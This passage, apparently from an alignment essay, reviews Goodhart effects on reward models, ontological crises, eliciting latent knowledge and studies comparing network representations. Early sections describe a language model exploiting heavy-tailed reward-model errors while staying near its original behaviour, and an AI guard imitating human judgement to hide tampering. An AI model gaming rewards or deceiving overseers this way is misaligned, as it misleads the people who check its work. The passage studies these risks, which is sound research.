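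*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the overrating equals the winner's lead over the average score times the noise's share of the variance, and identifies this overrating as the *optimizer's curse*. The curse is mild when the noise is normally distributed. Even if the noise varied as much as the true values, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4, still better than 99.97% of the plans.

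In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, in Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling the size of an extreme value makes it only about eight times rarer. If the noise has this distribution and still has a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that it adds 1 or more to a plan's score is about 1 in 5,000, compared with less than 1 in 10²² for normal noise.

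| Plans compared | True value of the winner, normal noise | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | about 1 |
| 1 billion | about 6 | less than 0.1 |

When the noise has heavy tails, the best of a million plans typically scores about 7, and roughly nine times out of ten that plan ranks first mainly because of noise. A wider search makes the result worse. But on randomly chosen plans, the correlation between score and true value is 0.995 for both kinds of noise, so a test on a few hundred plans could easily miss the difference between them.

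*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this is a general pattern. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the plans that score above a threshold falls back to that of a random plan as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, the average rises without limit, provided the true values have no upper limit. The title refers to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

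Their main result is that a common safeguard may not help when a *reward model*, a network that scores a language model's answers, has heavy-tailed errors. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Despite this penalty, the language model can behave as before almost all the time and, about once in every t answers, give one that scores above t. As t grows, those rare answers still raise the average score by about 1, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. A system could therefore behave almost exactly as people expect and still earn much of its score from rare answers that are no better than usual.

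Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used one of them to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two reward models, but it is little evidence of how a superintelligence's assessments would differ from ours.

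Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the AI scores every plan perfectly except those worth between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. A high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the selected plans levels off at 1 (they put the limit at zero, but the calculation gives 1). Something like this seems likely in practice, because an AI's assessments will probably differ most from ours for unusual plans, and a search is likely to turn those up.

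Searching harder can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and finds that the tail's effect can then change. In one of its cases, large discrepancies go with low true values, and the true value falls to zero fastest when the discrepancy has a *lighter* tail. This makes it hard to know in advance how much searching is safe.

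This is consistent with the simulation lemma. If two assessments never differ by more than ε, the noise has no tail, and the loss is at most 2ε even if the search covers a billion plans. The danger comes from relying on a small average difference when the lemma requires a limit on the difference for every plan. Capping the scores imposes a limit, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

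### The corridor with an extra cell

So far, both models have had the same list of states. If the lists differ, a goal stated in one model may have no definite meaning in the other. De Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis* and worked through a small example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell is worth 1 and the others 0. It then learns that the corridor has five cells, so its goal refers to a cell in a four-cell corridor that does not exist.

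De Blanc's solution is to look for a map φ from the new cells to the old ones, and a second map back again, that make each model as good a simulation of the other as possible. Starting in a new cell, one should be able to translate it into the old model, predict there what a step to the left or right will do, and translate the result back, and get nearly the right answer. The two models should also predict nearly the same sights. A computer search measured the errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and adjusted both maps to reduce them. The best of ten runs gave this map from new cells to old:

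| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can now carry its goal over. The value of a new cell s is the average value of the old cells it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o),

where the sum runs over the old cells o. The fifth cell gets a value of 1 and the others 0, so the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

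The result could have been different. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same cell, but in the new one they describe different cells, much as the signs of death no longer always occurred together once hospitals had ventilators. De Blanc considers it just about plausible that the agent should stop one step short of the end. His method selects the right end because the agent can see it, and no other new cell looks like it.

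The middle cell has no such feature. It looks the same as old cells 2 and 3, and it is two steps from the right end, like cell 2, and two steps from the left end, like cell 3. Swapping left and right exchanges old cells 2 and 3 but leaves the new middle cell in place, so the structure of the two corridors gives no reason to prefer either match. The small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 arises because the search did not find an exact solution.

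This ambiguity makes no difference for the original goal. But suppose the agent had wanted to be in the left half of the corridor, so that old cells 1 and 2 were each worth 1. The middle cell would then be worth 0.503. An agent that could walk left would do so and get 1. If it could only stay in the middle or accept an exactly even chance of being moved to the left end, it would stay, because 0.503 is more than 0.5. If the search had given 0.497 instead, the agent would have taken the chance. Its choice would therefore depend on an accident of the calculation, and learning more about the corridor would not help.

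De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. It also requires someone to write out both models in full and to keep the agent's sensors and actions the same. With a superintelligence, our own model would be the only one written in terms we understand.

### Diamond under new physics

The tutorial *ontology identification* considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems much easier to define than most human goals. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four others. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI that can represent only worlds made of indivisible atoms. They define its goal by counting the carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours.

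The AI then observes the results of nuclear experiments. We would like it to conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to keep making diamonds. But its programmers never told it to revise its goal in this way, and it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its simplest explanation may be that it lives in a simulation, run on an enormous computer made of such atoms. With that explanation it might still predict every experiment correctly, but it would try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and nobody can easily foresee what it would do to our world.

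The example is deliberately artificial, since no sensible designer would forbid an AI to think about nuclei. The tutorial argues that a realistic system would model the world at several levels, with "diamond" at a high level and atoms below it. If the lower level changed, the system could keep the higher one and connect it to the new description, much as chemists did when they learned about nuclei. But the tutorial says nobody has a formal theory of how to update such models, and it predicts problems well before an AI discovers new physics. If a system merely found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its programmers might no longer be able to find the concept.

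Even a successful translation leaves borderline cases. About 1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons instead of the usual six. They form the same bonds, so a jeweller has no reason to care, but an AI that is maximising diamond has to decide whether to count them. The old concept of diamond doesn't settle this, because nobody who used it knew about neutrons. The tutorial compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who had met only humans and rocks would find it easy to say what a person is. We can learn from biology how a chimpanzee's brain differs from ours, but that doesn't settle how much we should care about chimpanzees.

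### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known account of this problem in machine learning. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted pictures people like best. Some of those pictures may show a diamond only because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera, so the owner would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there.

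To answer the owner honestly, the AI must translate its model of the world into the owner's. The owner's model might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The AI's model might instead record what is at each point in space. The translation is then short, since a program can search the points for a diamond and report which of the owner's descriptions fits. It is longer if the AI's model describes molecules, longer still for atoms, and longer again for fields. Imitating the owner's judgement of the video takes the same effort in every case. At some point imitation becomes simpler than translation, and training that favours simple solutions will produce an imitator, which Christiano and colleagues named a human simulator, instead of a direct translator. In the worst case, the best predictive model contains nothing that resembles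 a diamond or a robber.

Christiano and colleagues do not think a mismatch over fundamental physics is very likely, and worry more about messy differences that people could not describe as higher or lower levels of the same picture. They also suggest an AI might forecast the distant future from principles about how ideas spread, without considering what any individual person believes or wants. Training that AI to answer questions would again risk producing a human simulator.

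"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to questions that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. If a thief quickly swaps a diamond for a fake, the AI must say so. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, either answer may be acceptable. The paper applies the same approach to concepts that are partly wrong. Suppose people who believe in miasma ask whether it made ten guests ill after a party. If the guests caught flu from one another, the AI should say yes, because infection usually causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned all ten, it should say no.

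Some researchers think there is a good chance that answers to clear questions would be enough for safety. An AI that keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser can leave the difficult questions to them. In a future that is going well, nobody should have to ask whether the people in it count as alive or healthy, so any doubt about this would be a sign that something had gone wrong. This argument makes the alien-concepts problem much smaller, because the translation has to be right only for clear cases. But it assumes that an AI can keep people safe relatively easily and still compete with less careful AIs.

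### Which decisions turn on borderline cases

The same concept can be precise enough for one decision and too vague for another. A shop assistant sorting diamonds from glass can ignore neutrons, and a hospital manager planning meals for 400 people does not need a theory of personhood. In both cases the options differ so much that disagreement about the concept would not change the decision.

A system that maximises a goal, by contrast, can create borderline cases on purpose. Suppose someone tells an AI to keep a billion people alive using as few resources as possible. It has reason to look for whatever needs the fewest resources and still counts as a person. That is likely to lie at the edge of the concept, where the AI's version and ours are most likely to differ. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the error comes from disagreement about a concept instead of from noise.

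One precaution is to count every borderline case as a failure. The corridor agent would give the middle cell a value of 0 and walk left, and the diamond-maker would lose about 1% of its carbon. Both can accept this because they have plenty of clear cases to choose from. The precaution also requires the AI to know which cases people would find doubtful. De Blanc's map marks the middle cell as doubtful by splitting it almost evenly, but a worse map might place a doubtful case firmly on one side.

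Sometimes every option involves a borderline case, as when a surgeon's donor is dead by one definition and alive by another. Similarly, a government that cannot decide whether chimpanzees count as persons must still allow or forbid experiments on them. In such decisions, a superintelligence could agree with us about every physical fact and still choose differently, because our concepts of death and personhood do not settle these cases.

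## Experiments that compare trained networks with one another and with known laws

How often a superintelligence would choose differently from us depends partly on how far its concepts differ from ours. Nobody can measure that difference yet, but researchers can check whether networks with different designs and training data come to resemble one another. They can also train a network on a simulated world and check whether it finds the law that governs that world.

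### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn by different methods and from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text will increasingly represent the same things as alike.

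Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned photographs. A vision network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language network does the same with its caption. For each item, one finds the k items whose lists are nearest to it in each network and counts how many of these neighbours the networks share. The score is

the average over all items of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

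Suppose there are six photographs, of a husky, a wolf, a cat, a bus, a lorry and a snowy field, and k is 2. The vision network might put the husky closest to the wolf and the snowy field, and the language network might put it closest to the wolf and the cat. One of the two neighbours matches, so the husky scores 0.5. The overall score is the average for all six items. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.4, because each item's two neighbours come from only five candidates. The actual test used 1,024 photographs and a k of 10, so the chance score was 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

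The overlap grew as the language models became more capable, and so did other measures of similarity. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view of science that Laudan attacked. They add that the hypothesis can also be read as the more modest claim that networks converge on similar statistics for the data they receive. Most of the later dispute is about whether even this modest claim is true, and which aspects of the networks' activity it covers.

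### Similarity that comes from size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One such score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two tables, one for each network, that record how similar the network's activity is for every pair of inputs. CKA is 1 if the two tables match apart from their overall scale. It is a global measure because it counts every pair of inputs, however far apart.

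CKA depends on a network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each input. If two networks gave each of 1,024 inputs a list of random numbers, their CKA would be about 0.06 with 64 numbers in each list, but about 0.5 with 1,024. Long random lists are all about equally unlike one another, so each network's table of similarities has large values where an input is compared with itself and small values everywhere else. The two tables therefore look alike, although neither network has learned anything.

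Greater depth can also raise the similarity score between two networks by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers of the two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, and the best of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

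Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data. They reassign the captions to the photographs at random, which destroys any real correspondence, and compute the score again. They do this 200 times and find the threshold τ that chance alone exceeds only about 5% of the time. They then rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match stays at 1:

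calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If the original score was the best match among many layers, researchers search for the best match again after every shuffle, so that the threshold accounts for how much searching raises the score by chance. Suppose two small networks score 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large ones score 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. When the scores are rescaled so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1, both pairs score 0.2, so the large networks only seemed more alike.

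Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, which makes sense because the chance score for shared neighbours does not depend on width. Comparing language models with video networks gave the same pattern, as long as the video networks were large.

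The networks' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between items, even close neighbours. This is something like the match between a street map of London and the Underground map, which shows which stations are next to each other but not how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues named the claim that networks share this weaker kind of match the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. They present it as a refinement of the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since matching all distances would guarantee matching neighbours, but not the reverse.

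### Structure against distance

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute this conclusion. In September, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one score survives calibration, either difference could be the reason.

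To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, like the cheapest road network that joins every town in a country. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. They also made stricter versions of both the local and the global scores, in which a shared link counts for less if the two networks disagree about its length. The weight of a link is

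exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and t sets how much disagreement the score tolerates. With t = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other still counts for half. With t = 0.01, a difference of 1% cuts its weight to about 0.37.

After calibration, the overlap between trees still grew with the networks' capability, as the overlap between neighbours did. Both trends flattened as the scoring required closer agreement on link lengths. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. Their strictest setting, t = 0.0001, is extreme, because a link loses most of its weight if its length differs between networks by a tenth of a percent. But the trends had already weakened at more moderate settings.

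The tree is a less global measure than it appears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In the networks they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with size.

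### Whether calibration removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can make a real trend disappear when the layer that matches best is not the layer that scores highest by chance. Suppose a middle layer gives the best match, with a CKA of 0.5, of which 0.1 is due to chance. A later layer scores 0.46, of which 0.45 is due to chance. After each shuffle, the later layer has the highest score, so the threshold is about 0.45. The calibrated score is then (0.5 − 0.45)/0.55, or 0.09. Comparing the middle layer with its own chance score would have given 0.44.

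If a family of networks gains such high-chance layers as it grows, the threshold can rise faster than the score. Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA rises with the size of the language model, on a scale from 1 (it always rises) to −1 (it always falls):

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
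| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the score rose faster than the threshold. In the other three families, it disappeared, shrank or reversed. When Shi and colleagues instead compared networks only at the middle layer or only at the last layer, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

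This seems right. The threshold for a best match works well for checking whether the match could be luck, but poorly as a measure of how much two networks have in common. The evidence for a global trend is also weak, though, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons each include only three model sizes, and three scores in random order have a one in six chance of rising throughout.

The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the networks' activity before comparing it. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the trend in the BLOOMZ family's middle layers fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. Everyone in the dispute had accepted the rise in shared neighbours, but in at least this family it depends on clipping.

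*Back into Plato's Cave* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the neighbour score on much larger collections, including one with a million captioned photographs. The overlap between vision and language networks collapsed unless k grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the networks share only a coarse structure. For instance, they might agree that a photograph of a husky belongs with other dogs but disagree about which ten of a hundred thousand dogs it most resembles.

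Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection makes the test harder, because the ten nearest photographs are then much closer to the original and the score measures agreement about finer distinctions. When they increased a collection from 256 photographs to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance score fell from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the networks went from about twice the chance score to about 14 times. But the overlap hardly fell for copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting points, so networks of the same kind can agree about fine distinctions on which vision and language networks mostly differ.

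A translation between two such networks would therefore work better for broad categories than for small differences. It may be good enough to tell a dog from a bus, but it would be less reliable in borderline cases, such as whether a patient on a ventilator is more like the living or the dead.

### Similarity before and after the answer

Two networks might represent a question in similar ways and still use different methods to answer it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such cases among 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

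Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at what they call the decision point, the first layer at which a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The average CKA between two models was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it. The difference was more than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs they compared. They conclude that the models converge on how they take in a problem but not on how they solve it.

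They also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct did the same for another model with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common result. When they removed the information that such probes relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a less restrictive test. The concepts seem to be translatable between the models but not in use, though the probe barely beat guessing, so they may have removed the wrong information.

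In a control experiment, untrained networks with random settings had an average CKA of 0.864, while the trained networks had 0.612. If CKA measured convergence on reality, training should have raised it. Usama and Chang argue that language models start out alike because they share a basic design, and that training then makes them less alike.

They did not calibrate their scores by shuffling, and the width effect could explain much of the 0.864, because each model uses thousands of numbers to represent each of only 800 problems. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because the overlap between nearest neighbours, which width does not inflate, was also higher for the untrained networks (0.592, against 0.435 for the trained ones and less than 0.01 expected by chance). Untrained networks probably agree because they receive the same text, so two problems with many words in common produce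 similar activity in any network of this design.

The figure of 0.274 is also uncertain. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the drop depends heavily on where one divides the network. Part of the drop may also come from the models' different vocabularies. Each model's last layers have to prepare a choice from its own list of words and word fragments, so the models might diverge near the end even if they had reasoned in the same way.

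The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, where the average CKA was 0.897, than on problems that most got right, where it was 0.830. One would expect the opposite, since models that can solve a problem have presumably understood something about the world. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they say this explanation needs independent testing.

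### Orbits without Newton's law

Similarity scores compare networks with one another, but nobody knows what score two networks should get if both have understood the world. Simulated worlds avoid this problem because the researchers choose the laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. The network saw only the positions of each star and its planets at regular intervals, and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even for solar systems it had never seen.

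Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits very well, but Newton's law of force applies to falling apples and tides too. To test whether the network had gone beyond predicting orbits and learned a law of force, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more to give the force on each planet. A network that already worked with forces should have learned this from a few examples, but this one gave poor answers.

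Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the force did not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

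The force test is hard because force depends on the planets' masses, which the network had little chance to work out. It saw only positions, and a heavy planet follows almost the same orbit as a light one that starts with the same position and velocity, though the force on the heavy planet is greater. The comparison model received the masses directly. The missing mass information may explain some of the strangeness in the formulas.

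Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in a simpler setting, the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves alone, and the networks learned to suggest legal moves about 90% of the time or more. The researchers then trained them on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. Two different series of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that represents the game as positions should give the same answer for both. On a measure of this consistency, a transformer, one common type of network, scored 0.703, while an otherwise identical network that had not been trained on any games before the new tasks scored 0.708.

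The networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The original training rewarded only getting the legal moves right. Knowing the legal moves is not enough to tell which player has more pieces, and networks that did better on the consistency measures also learned tasks like that one better.

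Like the Othello networks, the orbit network could predict its training data without learning the full state of its world. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is very small, so every orbit in the training data was an ellipse. Kepler's and Newton's models make the same predictions for such data. They differ when a comet passes close to Jupiter, but the training data included no such case.

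### Which training choices recover the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices in the network's design and training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, as if it were a word. The codes were random at first, so the network had to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. It never learned this well. When Liu and colleagues used a probe to read positions from the codes, the probe accounted for only 86% of the variation. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately, and it needs distances to calculate the force of gravity.

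Using fewer intervals improved the map, and entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers made it unnecessary to learn one. But to predict a long path, the network has to use its own predictions as input, and with ordinary numbers, small errors built up until a planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct errors. The network then predicted orbits better than the best version that used intervals, but it still did not work with forces the way Newton did.

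The choice that made the difference was how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (present position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out the acceleration.

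Liu and colleagues used probes to look for the quantities that characterize each model, which are the size and shape of the ellipse for Kepler's and the force for Newton's. In a network given 100 past positions, the probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. In a network given two positions, they accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse. The first network had in effect learned Kepler's model and the second Newton's, although both were trained on the same orbits.

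The Newtonian network made larger errors than the networks with longer memories because, with noisy data, an ellipse fitted to 100 points is more reliable than an acceleration calculated from two. This is a problem for the argument that pressure to predict well leads to shared concepts, since here that pressure favoured ellipses. Newton's concept appeared only when the researchers restricted the network's memory, and they knew what restriction to impose because they already knew Newton's law.

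The result fits the natural abstraction hypothesis's premise that limited memory pushes a system towards short summaries. A planet's position and velocity briefly summarize everything that matters about its past. But a superintelligence would presumably have far more memory than a person, and might do well with models that use long histories directly. A human physicist who searched such a system for forces might find only a rough correlation, like the one probes detected in the network with the long memory.

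Liu and colleagues expect a network that works with forces to cope better with situations unlike its training, since the law stays the same when the orbits change, but they did not test this. If they are right, a system that has to deal with comets, rockets and colliding stars as well as planets would benefit from learning Newton's law, whatever the size of its memory. Li and colleagues distinguish between information that can be decoded from a network's activity and information the network uses. The probes showed only that forces could be decoded, because Liu and colleagues did not change the activity to see whether the predictions changed too.

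### Whether two AI scientists agree

Separately trained networks seem to learn more similar theories when their training data is more varied. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many copies of one network from different random starting points and compared the theories they learned. The data came from standard physics problems, such as pendulums and orbits.

Physicists have two standard ways to describe such systems with a single function. For a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and suitable units, these functions are

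H = ½v² + ½x² and L = ½v² − ½x².

The first, called the *Hamiltonian*, is the total energy. The second, the *Lagrangian*, is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the spring. Each has its own rule for turning the function into a prediction, and both rules give an acceleration of −x. Two scientists could therefore use different functions and always agree about where the weight will be.

Fu and colleagues' network learns one function for each physical system, and a final layer turns that function into predictions. All systems share this layer, so the network must learn one rule that works for every system it is trained on. The layer can combine 172 terms, including those needed for the two standard descriptions and for many others that no physicist uses.

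One network trained on the spring alone predicted the motion accurately and learned a function that looked much like the total energy. But its rule spread nearly all of its weight over 42 terms, although one would have been enough. Most of the important terms rose and fell together, so the network had in effect expressed the same quantity in many ways. With so little data, nothing in the training limited it to one of them.

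As Fu and colleagues added more systems, the networks' theories became more alike, though the networks sometimes split into groups with different theories. The theories mostly resembled the Hamiltonian description at first, then shifted towards the Lagrangian one as the systems became more complicated. Each network's random starting point still strongly affected what it learned.

The data format partly explains this shift. The networks received positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian description. The Hamiltonian description requires momentum, which can be hard to calculate from velocity. In a double pendulum, for example, the momentum of each arm depends on how fast both are moving. If the networks had received momentum instead of velocity, they might have settled on the Hamiltonian description. Fu and colleagues also limited the choice to 172 terms, all based on a form of theory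 that human physicists invented, so no network could have found a completely alien theory.

The experiment is still mildly encouraging. Even within this limited range of possible theories, many fit a single spring, but most were ruled out when they had to explain several systems at once. A superintelligence would have to explain far more systems. Agreement could still be incomplete, because more data about a spring will never decide between the two standard descriptions. Physicists can translate easily between them, so this kind of disagreement would do little harm.

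### From likeness among networks to likeness to people

None of these experiments includes a person, so they bear on human concepts only if whatever makes networks resemble one another also makes them resemble us. The structure of the world would have that effect, since people and networks share the same world, but the other likely causes would not, or at least not for long.

One of these causes is the data, because most large networks learn from records that people chose to make. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025), which found that overlap between training sets makes networks more similar. Shared data could make networks resemble people too, but only while the networks keep learning from us. Another cause is a common design, which human brains do not share. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons are transformers, and the high scores of untrained language models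 suggest that sharing a design is enough to produce a good deal of similarity.

Agreement between vision and language networks is the best evidence that such agreement comes from the world itself, because pixels and words have so little in common. But the captions in these tests were written by people who were looking at the photographs or knew what they showed, so the agreement may reflect what people notice in a scene rather than the scene itself. A stronger test would pair recordings that involve no human description, such as the sound of a machine and the vibration of the floor beneath it.

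Similarity is also not transitive. Suppose one network shares five of its ten nearest neighbours for "husky" with a second network, and the second shares its other five with a person. Both overlaps are far greater than chance, but the first network and the person may have no neighbours in common.

Landau and Keren raise a more basic difficulty, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a person's brain enters a certain state whenever they see a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We would normally say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for one. But if we only know what the state correlates with, we could equally say that it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and that there was no mistake. Even if two networks matched perfectly on every photograph in a test, we could not tell from their similarity which of these concepts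 they had.

Landau and Keren favour the view that a state's meaning depends on what the rest of the system does with it. For example, a state is probably about dogs if the network's later layers use it to decide whether to throw a stick. If this view is right, researchers would have to trace how a network uses its concepts as well as measure how it arranges them.

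## Comparisons of networks with people, including systems that surpass them

Researchers can also compare networks with people directly, including networks that have overtaken people at some task.

Chris Olah expected networks that surpass people to have concepts that are sharp but "quite alien", according to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In his view, networks slightly stronger than the simplest models have confused concepts because they are too small to hold the ones they need, and their concepts become clearer to us as they get stronger. Olah had seen this in image networks, where InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would become alien.

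Hubinger warns that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views. He also suspects that the last part of the curve only reflects the limits of unaided humans, and that a person with AI help might still understand stronger systems.

If Olah is right, networks' concepts should become more like ours as the networks approach human ability, then less like ours as they surpass it. The unfamiliar concepts should also help these networks outperform us.

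### Better image networks, worse models of the brain

Vision has the longest record of such comparisons. In 2013 Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in the *inferotemporal cortex*, a late stage of the visual system in monkeys and people. For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better.

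That trend has reversed, as Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They tested 135 networks against recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. They showed each monkey 14 photographs many times, shifting the photograph's position each time to find which parts of it made a neuron fire. They then fitted a linear function from a network's activity to the neurons' activity and tested it on a photograph they had left out.

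The networks that were best at recognising objects were no longer the best at predicting neurons' responses. One with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted them only as well as one with 74.3%. More training data and newer designs did not help. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces, while the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds.

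*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to several hundred networks. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy on ImageNet and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the monkeys' neurons only about as well as a small network from 2019. On a separate public benchmark, the fit to neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined as accuracy rose further. At the peak, networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses.

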